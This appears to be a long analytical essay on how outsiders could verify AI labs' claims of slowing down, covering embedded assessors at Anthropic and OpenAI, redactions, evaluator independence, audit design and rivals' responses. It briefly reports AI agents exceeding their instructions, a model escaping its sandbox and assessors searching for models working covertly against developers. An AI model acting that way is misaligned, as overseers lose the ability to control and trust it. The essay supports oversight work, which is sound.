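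OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes their assignments in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, will look for signs that models work covertly against their developers, and ask whether OpenAI would notice. METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and has provisionally agreed to test the company's monitoring again. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and manipulation. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. None of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI paused when it said it did.

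The published terms are most detailed for METR at Anthropic and for Apollo Research and Transluce at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, for six people; Anthropic can decline individual requests | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and researchers, for six people | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, plus selected tests and transcripts |
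| Veto over the report | None | None, but Apollo can use what staff say only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently | None, but Transluce can publish no results about internal-only models |
| Redaction | Non-public information | Confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Delay of publication | METR published its first assessment a week after the work ended | OpenAI can request one | OpenAI sees the report in advance and can request one |
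| End of the arrangement | No law obliges Anthropic to continue | Fixed term of four months | Fixed term of six weeks, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 |

OpenAI has delivered less than Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than employee-level access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* calls Transluce's access "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant further requests, although Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Mowshowitz is glad the pilot exists and thinks it may well satisfy the White House Accord, but he sees it as a retreat from the September pledge.

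For a claim of restraint, the worst of these terms is the ban on publishing results about internal-only models, because a withheld model is internal-only by definition. Under Transluce's agreement, an assessor that discovered OpenAI was constantly using a supposedly shelved model could tell the public nothing about its tests of that model. The assessor could still tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which gets the complete report without redactions. The committee has some power over the company, but rivals have little reason to rely on it.

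Apollo's rule about interviews could also be awkward. Many of the people who know why a lab changed a date will explain it only in conversation. If OpenAI declined to attest to their account, Apollo could publish the refusal, as Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses in describing Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work. That would be better than silence, but readers would learn only that there was something OpenAI wouldn't confirm.

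### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of 5 November is the fullest trial so far of what an outsider can learn and then pass on. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had evaluators inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October, doing the work of two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. They had started a month before Amodei made embedded evaluators company policy in his essay.

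METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It relied mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, where scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

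Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. METR also had the scores of unreleased models, which make that argument much harder. In addition, it obtained the date on which each model became available to most Anthropic employees, which no outsider could have worked out without access. Brinsa (2026) singles out this date in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. An auditor would need almost exactly this date to check whether Anthropic kept to its promised 14-day waits.

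But METR still relied largely on what Anthropic gave it. Brinsa reports that the team used records and interviews, and neither requested nor received the chance to try the unreleased models. A company determined to mislead could have supplied false scores, although many employees would have had to keep quiet.

Like OpenAI's loss curve, the method is too coarse to detect a short delay. If Anthropic made no progress for six weeks of a year, the measured speed would fall from 1.9 times the old rate to about 1.7. Both figures are well inside the confidence interval, so an auditor has to check the schedules instead.

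#### The August risk report

On the same day, METR published a second document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. It also thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR had read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's report, which Brinsa compares. They differed in emphasis. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put the central estimate just under two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have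 been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence was accurate. Anthropic's best guess was below two, and it thought the guess was more likely to be too high than too low. But the public sentence would have left a reader less worried than the internal version, and only someone with access to both could have pointed this out. Claims of restraint can be slanted in the same way. "We moved pretraining from November to January" could be accurate even if the private schedule listed November as the best case.

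#### What METR could not publish

Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it redacted most of METR's best evidence. In October the company had described its redactions as narrow. Their purpose may have been narrow, but they covered the intermediate measures, the estimates of algorithmic progress and the details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR lists these categories so that readers know what kind of evidence is missing. Bot Mutiny reports that METR also concedes that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

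Earlier work under weaker terms produced fewer redactions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed a different part of the August report for METR, under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic cut nothing, but the reviewers had seen only the internal report. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR found that, apart from redactions marked in the text, none of them had removed anything important to its conclusions. Deeper access seems to lead to heavier redaction, especially when the subject is how fast a lab is improving and why.

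An audit of a delay might work better. Once Anthropic has announced that it moved a training run from November to January, an auditor can confirm those dates without revealing anything new to competitors. But to show that nothing else would have delayed the run, the auditor also has to know when the chips arrived and when the data was ready, and competitors would want that information.

Midway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. Anthropic may have had an innocent reason, such as the difficulty of deciding what counts as safety work. But this is the check that would show whether a lab that has postponed a run is using the time for safeguards, and Anthropic was able to cancel it.

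### Is METR independent enough?

Gyges (2026) wrote *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* four days after Amodei's essay. Gyges answers "No" in the subtitle and raises three main objections.

The most serious objection is that the two organisations are too close. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside. There are also financial ties. METR takes no cash from labs but accepts free tokens, which are the labs' main product. According to Gyges, its recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving paid for. Coefficient's main funders are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president.

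Gyges also considers METR far too small, with about 35 employees compared to Anthropic's thousands. The last objection is that METR has no power, because its evaluators know Anthropic can dismiss them.

Karpf, who has long written about technology executives' manifestos, doubts that private monitoring can last. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he notes that the government requires banks to accept on-site supervisors and backs this up with fines. He also asks who pays the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and he argues that someone with the same desk, data and skills who earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for one. He therefore expects evaluators either to move between evaluating labs and working for them or to be outmatched. He compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed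 in 2001.

METR's November report confirms Karpf's prediction in a small way. One member of the team had been talking to Anthropic about a job, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. It also acknowledged that it might lose access in the future if it criticised redactions, which is Gyges's last point.

The Enron comparison is less apt on fees. Andersen earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, about half of it for work other than auditing, and would have lost all of that by refusing to sign. METR is funded by donations, so it would lose tokens and access rather than fees. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR uses the tokens for evaluations, research and engineering, so losing them would certainly affect its work. Goodfire has a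 greater potential conflict of interest. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, and he thinks its assignment looks a lot like contract work.

#### METR's record

METR's published work is the best reply to the charge that it is too close to the labs it reviews. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of its own staff that was too small and too coarse, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release.

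METR's published finding that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate is more persuasive than the headline finding of November, that Anthropic had doubled its pace. The November finding was embarrassing for a chief executive who was calling for a slowdown, but it might also have pleased investors a few weeks before the company's shares went on sale. The finding of inadequate evidence had no such benefit for Anthropic.

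Redaction makes all of Gyges's objections more serious. If an evaluator publishes its evidence, other people can examine the same data and expose a biased judgement. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, makes a similar case in a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She accepts that outsiders will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but doesn't want them to have to rely on evaluators' judgement on hard scientific questions. She warns that if evaluators deliver only a verdict, companies can get away with choosing friendly ones. In November most of the best evidence stayed inside Anthropic, so readers had to rely on METR's character, which makes its friendships relevant.

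Several evaluators would help, provided they check the same thing. If the checker with a one-in-five chance of approving anything were joined by a second whose weaknesses are unrelated to the first's, two passes would raise an outsider's confidence from 30% to about 82%. The second pass adds much less if both checkers work from the same office and read the same company-supplied spreadsheet. OpenAI's four assessors mostly cover different subjects, so they will seldom be able to contradict each other.

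#### Power and publicity

Unlike METR, US bank examiners have a legal right to see the records of the banks they examine, and obstructing an examination is a crime. But they don't publish their reports or ratings, so the public can't learn much from them directly. They also don't always use their power fully. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after Federal Reserve examiners had identified many of its weaknesses, and the Fed concluded in its own review that the examiners had done too little to make the bank fix them.

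To prove that it held back a capability, a lab has to open records it would rather keep closed, and its rivals have to hear the result. METR can publish its findings, but it can't force a lab to open its records. Congress could supply some of that power. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks legislators should want to see the full METR report.

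Illinois has passed the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). From 2028, developers covered by the law can't choose to go without an auditor, which fixes the weakest point of the present arrangements. But if developers choose and pay their own auditors, as listed companies do, Karpf's worry about Enron will apply more strongly than it does to METR. An annual audit would also come late for a 14-day wait or a six-week delay. And if a company made its promise in an essay, an auditor who compares its conduct with its published safety framework won't be checking that promise.

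Whether thirty-five people are too few depends on the job. They can't watch everything Anthropic does, but METR's autumn assessment took about 27 person-weeks, and whether one training run started late is a much narrower question than how fast a whole company is progressing.

### Why testing the model is not enough

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested a nearly finished model shortly before release. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort such tests by how much of the model the evaluators can reach, how much the company tells them and how long they have. They combine these into three levels:

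- AL1 is black-box access, in which evaluators send requests and read the replies, with minimal information about the model.
- AL2 is grey-box access, which adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, along with substantial information.
- AL3 is white-box access, in which evaluators can examine all of the internals and retrain the model, with comprehensive information.

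Labs give outside testers anywhere from no time to more than 20 business days. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

Real tests don't always fit one level of access. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September, it had black-box access for ten business days, during which it could send the model requests and read its reasoning. But METR also received scores on 212 benchmarks and answers to a questionnaire, and interviewed a member of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic could then review and edit METR's summary, although METR signed off on the final text.

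Evaluators with more access to a model can test its abilities better, and Charnock and colleagues expect them to miss fewer dangerous ones. But more access would do very little to verify most claims of restraint. An evaluator with white-box access to every model Anthropic has ever trained could not tell from the weights that the next training run had been due to start in November. Evidence of such plans is in calendars, contracts, job records and people's memories.

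Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that safety tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, because those problems arose much earlier in development. Much of the risk also depends on a company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every internal use of a model.

An auditor checking whether a lab held back a capability needs access that starts before the lab decides to do so. An auditor who arrives afterwards can read only the documents that people kept.

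#### How sure the auditor has to be

Accountants distinguish two levels of assurance, neither of which is a guarantee, and the distinction suits restraint claims well. For *reasonable assurance*, they gather enough evidence to state a conclusion, such as that the accounts give a fair picture of the company. For *limited assurance*, they do less work and state only that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the accounts are wrong.

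An auditor could give reasonable assurance about dates, because a planned start leaves traces in several places, some of them outside the company. It could give at most limited assurance that there was no other training run, since it can never be certain it has seen every machine. It could also give at most limited assurance about the motive, by searching thoroughly for a memo that contradicts the official reason and reporting that it found none.

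Cotra thinks much of the talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies' safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to confirm or refute. She would rather have evaluators produce new evidence about risk. Her criticism fits a claim such as "our model is well aligned", but a claim to have moved a start date by six weeks is much more precise, so auditors could reasonably begin with claims of that kind.

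### An audit of a six-week delay

Suppose a lab announces, as Anthropic did on 30 November, that it has postponed pretraining by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. If the lab agrees to an audit, the auditor has five questions to answer.

| Question | Records | People to interview |
|---|---|---|
| When did the lab plan to start? | Schedules, budgets and chip reservations from before the decision, with their edit histories | The manager of the training schedule; the cloud provider's account manager |
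| What else would have held up the run? | Chip deliveries, readiness of data and code, and how late the last few runs started | The leads for hardware, data and pretraining |
| Did the run begin early under another name? | Job records and bills for every large cluster, plus a random sample of chips | The engineers who operate the clusters |
| What did the lab do with the time? | The division of computing power before and during the delay, staff transfers, finished security work | People who changed teams, and the managers they left |
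| Why did it wait? | Minutes, memos and messages from the weeks around the decision; the incident log | Those who made the decision, and anyone who argued against it |

The auditor should get the most important records from someone other than the lab. Accountants write directly to a company's bank to confirm its balance instead of accepting the company's copy of the statement. Similarly, a cloud provider can confirm when the lab reserved its chips and when it changed the reservation.

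The auditor, not the lab, should choose whom to interview, and should talk to people one at a time without their managers. A good opening question to ask is when they first heard that the run wouldn't start in November. Suppose a data engineer, a hardware buyer and a cluster operator all name the same week before anyone has shown them a document. To fake this agreement, the lab would have had to coach all three. People who opposed the delay are especially useful to interview, because they have no reason to make it look nobler than it was.

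An outside audit should start during the delay rather than after it. The auditor can then copy the schedules before anyone has a motive to change them, and can watch the clusters while the run is supposed to be on hold. METR is unusually well placed to do this at Anthropic. Its autumn assessment ended on 29 October, just before pretraining was due to begin in November, and the material it received included forecasts of a future model's metrics. It may already have seen a document that gives the original start date.

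Three people might finish such an audit in four weeks, though that is a guess based on METR's much broader assessment. Getting the lab to accept the terms could take longer. The lab would have to agree in advance not to redact the planned date, the actual date or the verdict, and to let the auditor use employees' statements without the company's attestation. It would also have to open the records on how it divides its computing power, which Anthropic decided not to let METR examine in the autumn. The auditor would need the right to announce it if the lab ended the audit early.

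What could the auditor sign at the end? Take the invented lab from the discussion of motive, which was waiting for both chips and security work. The strongest honest sentence would be something like this:

> Records made before the decision, which we confirmed with the company's cloud provider, show that the company planned to begin pretraining on 9 November. It began on 5 January. Late chips would have delayed the start until 10 December in any case. We found no earlier run on the machines disclosed to us, and we found nothing in the minutes or our interviews that contradicts the company's stated reason for the other 26 days.

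The parts about dates and chips are conclusions that the auditor should be prepared to defend. In the rest, the auditor reports a search that found nothing. The phrase "on the machines disclosed to us" is uncomfortable for the lab, but without it the auditor would be vouching for buildings nobody had visited. The auditor also could not write that the company waited out of caution, because the directors might have had another reason that none of them wrote down or mentioned.

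Before the audit begins, the lab and the auditor could publish the sentence with the dates left blank. Readers would then know what the audit was supposed to establish, and they could ask about any date still blank in the final version.

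## Whether one lab's delay has changed its rivals' timing

The delay does little for the world if a competitor trains the same kind of model on the original date, even if the auditor signs that statement and everyone believes it. Labs that hold back often hope others will follow, and how much they lose by waiting depends on whether others also wait.

### What would count as evidence

A lab's delay has changed a rival's timing if the rival acted later or earlier than it would have without the delay. To establish this, outsiders need to identify the rival's planned date or the trend in its timing before the delay, show that its timing changed after it learned of the delay, and find no better explanation for the change.

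Suppose lab A announces a pause on 1 February. Lab B, which told its cloud provider in December that it would launch on 1 March, launches on 15 April, 45 days late. Lab C designs drugs and doesn't compete with A, but it uses the same chip supplier as B and launches 30 days late because its chips arrived late. If late chips delayed B by the same amount, A's pause explains at most 15 of B's 45 days. It explains none of them if B's model also failed a safety test in February.

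Rivals can respond to a delay in four ways:

- They slow down, so their next training run or launch comes later than planned.
- They carry on as planned.
- They speed up, because they see a chance to get ahead or have learned that something is possible.
- They copy the safety practice, such as staged release or outside assessors, without slowing down.

People easily mistake copying for slowing, because both come with announcements about caution.

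### GPT-2 and its replicas

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 and withheld the largest version for almost nine months. By the end of May, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI had trained Grover, a model of the same size that could write and detect fake news. On 22 August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University released a full-size replica of GPT-2, which they estimated cost about $50,000 in cloud computing to train. That was 189 days after OpenAI's announcement and 75 days before it released its own version.

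OpenAI persuaded some people to wait. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, built his own version of GPT-2 and planned to publish it on 1 July, but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI staff and others. He explained his decision publicly, so this is one of the few cases with a planned release date, a change of plan and a stated reason. OpenAI reported in August 2019 that Hugging Face and the Grover team had adopted similar staged releases, and that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

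So OpenAI's caution led others to adopt the practice and delayed at least one copy, but it didn't stop anyone from training larger models. That August, the chipmaker Nvidia announced a language model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as GPT-2.

### Two labs that waited before ChatGPT

Anthropic held back Claude in 2022 to avoid starting a race, but it didn't announce the delay, so its competitors had no example to follow. Rumours of a withheld product can still reach rivals. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *Inside the Chaos at OpenAI* (The Atlantic, 2023) that OpenAI's leaders had heard Anthropic was building a chatbot and wanted to release their own first. OpenAI put a chat interface on an existing model and launched it as ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. If that account is right, Anthropic's unreleased model helped to start the race anyway.

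Google had waited even longer. It described a chatbot called Meena in January 2020 and a more capable one, LaMDA, in May 2021, but gave the public very little access to either. It held them back partly for safety and partly because a chatbot that makes things up could seriously damage a search company's reputation. OpenAI knew about both systems and still launched ChatGPT.

Google's managers declared a "code red" in December and reassigned staff. The company announced its chatbot, Bard, 68 days after ChatGPT's launch and opened it to the public in the United States and Britain on 21 March 2023, 111 days after the launch. This is the best-documented case of one lab changing another's timing, but OpenAI did so by releasing a product, and neither lab's restraint slowed OpenAI down.

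### 2023: a letter and a policy

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all labs to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading lab announced a pause. Google said in May that it was training Gemini, which it later presented as stronger than GPT-4. Elon Musk signed the letter and founded an AI company, xAI, the same year.

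Altman told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. He also criticised the letter and said OpenAI was doing other work on top of GPT-4. His remark is not evidence that the letter delayed anything unless a plan from before 22 March shows an earlier start for GPT-5.

Amodei didn't support a pause in 2023 either. In his September 2026 essay, he writes that the idea "made little sense back then" because models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He compares such research to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

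Anthropic had more success later in 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it published on 19 September. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Anthropic probably deserves some of the credit, but the British government had also asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before its November 2023 summit, and another summit took place in Seoul the same month Google DeepMind published its framework. None of the three companies committed to a later launch date in these documents.

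Amodei explains in his November essay how a practice can spread this way. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few people have done this, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls the process a "Race to the Top". Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about its importance.

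Recruitment also puts much less pressure on a company to delay a model than to publish a policy document. A competitor can match Anthropic's document within months and at little cost, but matching a delay means giving up sales.

### After Mythos Preview

OpenAI was selling a comparable model about two weeks after Anthropic announced that it was withholding Claude Mythos Preview. On 14 April 2026, a week after the announcement, OpenAI offered vetted security professionals GPT-5.4-Cyber, an existing model modified to refuse fewer requests for security work. On 23 April it released GPT-5.5 to paying users. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in two of ten attempts. Mythos Preview had completed the same attack in three of ten. With so few attempts, the difference could easily be due to chance.

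Anthropic's decision almost certainly didn't cause either release. Training and testing a model like GPT-5.5 takes months, so most of the work was over before 7 April. OpenAI had also started its vetted-access programme for security work in February, so it wasn't copying Project Glasswing. Anthropic put its own Mythos-class model on general sale on 9 June, 47 days after GPT-5.5.

Anthropic's caution still gave its partners some time to fix flaws before attackers could buy similar help. But how much time they had depended on OpenAI's schedule, which Anthropic didn't control.

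Google, one of the Glasswing partners, released Gemini 4, its next full generation of models, in the autumn. The Chinese lab DeepSeek released the weights of a preview of its V4 model on 24 April, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation judged it to be about eight months behind the frontier. Amodei's range of 6 to 12 months would put a Chinese equivalent of Mythos Preview between October 2026 and April 2027. These dates give no evidence that a Chinese lab changed its plans because Anthropic held a model back.

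### What Amodei's call changed in autumn 2026

The order of events makes Amodei's first essay look less important, although the months around it at first seem like the best case for imitation. He called for slower progress on 12 September, and within three weeks OpenAI had endorsed the idea, paused training and held back a release.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Could the essay have caused it? |
|---|---|---|
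| 18 August | OpenAI discloses that it has halted part of its frontier training | No |
| 11 September | Altman is reported to have raised a joint pause with his staff | No |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier* | |
| 12–14 September | Altman and Musk endorse the call | Yes |
| Week of 21 September | OpenAI pauses training of its most advanced models again | Possibly, but its agents had exceeded their instructions |
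| 28 September | OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | Possibly, but the model had failed the company's own tests |
| October and November | Google releases four models in seven weeks | No |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 | No |
| 16 November | OpenAI names four embedded assessors | Probably, in part |

OpenAI was already moving towards a slowdown. Heath linked its August pause to an unreleased model that had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) described the company's position three days before Amodei's essay. On 11 September Siddiqui reported that Altman had used a recent staff meeting to discuss coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs. He connected the change to warnings from former researchers, resignations and the disclosures about OpenAI's agents.

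The essay did prompt the endorsements. Musk posted "Dario is right", according to Gibson's *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reported that Altman took up Amodei's word "pacing" and said the shift towards safety would have a cost but would be worth it. Neither man named a training run or launch that he would reschedule. Musk had given similar warnings for years while building his own models, so his agreement is very weak evidence that xAI will change its schedule.

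OpenAI's September decisions affected its schedule, but they had likely causes other than Amodei's essay. The training pause followed the disclosures about its agents, and Beaumont reported that the company would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. The announcement that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra came on the eve of a White House meeting with AI executives. The essay may have made that decision easier to announce, because a company looks less weak when its main rival has just asked everyone to slow down. To credit the essay with more, an outsider would need to see from OpenAI's early September plans that the same test results would not have stopped the launch.

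OpenAI later said the September pause hurt its competitive position, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026). That supports the claim that the pause was genuine, but fixing a defective product can also put a company at a disadvantage, even when nobody has asked it to slow down.

The embedded assessors are the most likely effect of the call. Amodei proposed them, Altman immediately promised the same, and OpenAI announced a weaker form 65 days after the essay. The White House Accord pushed in the same direction, since it committed both companies to independent auditors. Even if the call did have this effect, OpenAI copied a practice, and no launch date changed as a result.

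Labs also copied each other in the opposite direction. OpenAI published its pretraining losses on 22 November, and twelve days later Kaplan published Anthropic's, calling it "responding in kind". On 30 November, hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. 凤凰网 notes that their proposal is less specific than Amodei's and doesn't mention government intervention. Altman and Brockman say they want common standards to keep more cautious companies from falling behind, which is a reason to doubt that either company expects the other to follow a unilateral delay.

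Google shows no sign of having slowed. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) counts four models in the seven weeks to 18 November. This doesn't prove that Google sped up in response to the call by Anthropic's chief executive for the industry to slow down, because companies prepare such releases months ahead, and several can come from one large training run. It is safest to say only that Google carried on releasing models. Anthropic did too, and its Fable 5.2 came out 58 days after the call.

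Anthropic itself may be an example of a rival slowing, though this case has attracted much less notice. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post pointed out that OpenAI had already lost about six weeks to its safety problems that autumn. Anthropic then delayed its pretraining by six weeks. OpenAI's trouble may have let Anthropic wait without falling behind. Amodei says Anthropic acted to hold itself to a higher standard, and both could be true. An auditor who read the minutes could check whether OpenAI's pause came up.

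### How much time a delay gains

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group to which Lifland belongs, uses a computer model of AI research to estimate how much such measures would postpone two milestones. One is an AI that matches the best human AI researchers and fully automates their work. The other, a more capable system, could automate nearly all white-collar work. Lifland gives these median delays:

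| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The figures for a 14-day wait assume that the lab keeps to it throughout the period when AI speeds up its own development. Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining gains much less in the same model, two to three days.

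A 14-day wait before each model is used can postpone a distant milestone by more than 14 days. Each model starts helping with research late, so its successor arrives late and then waits another 14 days. Each wait sets research back by less than 14 days, though, because researchers keep working with the previous model. Gould and Bostock ran the group's latest model separately and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days. Häggström's simpler calculation gave 84 days for the 14-day wait.

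These estimates rest on assumptions that could easily be wrong. For the longer wait, Lifland assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which he calls generous. Anthropic's pledge covers only models that advance the frontier. Lifland also stresses that the results are medians of wide distributions.

Changing one assumption can shift the forecast far more than any of these waits. In a model derived from the group's work, ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, supposes that AI improves only slowly at judging whether a result has real value, which is harder to measure than a test score. If that judgement improves by half a standard deviation per year of progress at the 2025 pace, AI that can do nearly all white-collar work arrives in February 2029. If it improves by three standard deviations, as the AI Futures model assumes, the date is June 2027. Given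 this 20-month gap, "two to three days" is more useful for comparing policies than as a precise measurement.

By that comparison, limits on computing power do much more. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that letting companies use only 15% of their computing power to improve capabilities, starting in January 2027, would delay the period of very rapid AI progress by about a year. The company in their worked example uses 64% before the limit. Larsen and Dean are not very confident in any given detail. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026), members of the same group, rate such limits as similar to waiting periods or slightly better, though they may well change their minds. Ideally, they would combine the two.

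Amodei, whom Lotz quotes, describes the six-week delay as "very substantial". He is measuring it against the distance between competitors, and six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead. This doesn't contradict Lifland's estimate, which measures how much later dangerous AI arrives.

If Lifland is right, however, Anthropic also gives up less than Amodei suggests. A lab that reaches the same research capabilities two or three days later loses only that much of its research lead, though its next product may go on sale weeks late. The delay would then gain the world little time, and rivals would learn little from it about how much Anthropic is willing to sacrifice.

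One lab's delay may postpone a capability's arrival by even less time than the lab itself loses. Suppose Anthropic would reach some dangerous capability on 1 July and OpenAI on 8 July. If Anthropic alone loses 14 days, the capability still arrives on 8 July, seven days later than before, and OpenAI gets there first. If OpenAI would have been first anyway, Anthropic's delay doesn't change the date at all. A longer postponement requires rivals to slow down too.

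### Why outsiders would miss a short delay

Even if rivals did slow down by a few weeks, public data would hardly show it. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, six weeks of progress is worth

14 × 42/365 ≈ 1.6 points

and 14 days is worth about half a point. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, five points above the previous leader, GPT-6 Astra. Those five points equal about 130 days of progress at the average rate, yet the two models came out only about two months apart. An analyst who saw Anthropic's next model score 1.6 points below the trend couldn't tell a delay from the usual unevenness between models.

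Launch dates are a little better, but they are irregular too. Suppose a rival's launches usually miss their expected dates by a standard deviation of 30 days, and the misses follow a bell curve. About 8% of launches would then come at least 42 days late with no special caution. If the rival responds to another lab's restraint by slipping only 14 days, about a third of its ordinary launches would be at least that late. To distinguish a steady 14-day shift from zero at two standard errors, an analyst would need

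n = (2 × 30 / 14)² ≈ 18.4

or 19 launches, all subject to the same shift. At one major launch every two months, that would take more than three years.

A larger effect would be visible in the index, which would fall 14 points below its trend if every leading lab went a year without a higher score. To detect a change as short as six weeks, outsiders need the rival's internal schedule, so the rival would also have to accept an audit. Larsen and Dean propose that companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power and have an independent auditor check the figures, so that competitors could trust a company that says it is pacing itself. The same disclosures from competitors would also show whether they had responded.

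### When slowing down is the best reply

Game theory gives some reason to expect different rivals to respond differently. A rival gains from racing because it is more likely to win, and loses because haste makes an accident more likely. It should slow down if

(p_race − p_slow) × V < H

where p_race and p_slow are its chances of winning if it races or slows, V is the value of winning, and H is the harm that it expects to suffer from the extra risk. Suppose V is 100 and H is 20. The rival should then race only if doing so adds more than 20 percentage points to its chance of winning. These invented figures show how another lab's restraint can affect that decision:

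| Rival's position | Other lab | Chance of winning if it slows | Chance if it races | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind | Races | 5% | 15% | Slow |
| Behind | Slows | 20% | 50% | Race |
| Ahead | Races | 50% | 80% | Race |
| Ahead | Slows | 85% | 95% | Slow |

With these numbers, a pause by the leader makes the follower race, and a pause by the follower lets the leader slow down. A follower that is far behind has little to gain from racing until the leader pauses and gives it a chance to catch up. The leader's response to a follower's pause would fit the suggestion that Anthropic paused because OpenAI had.

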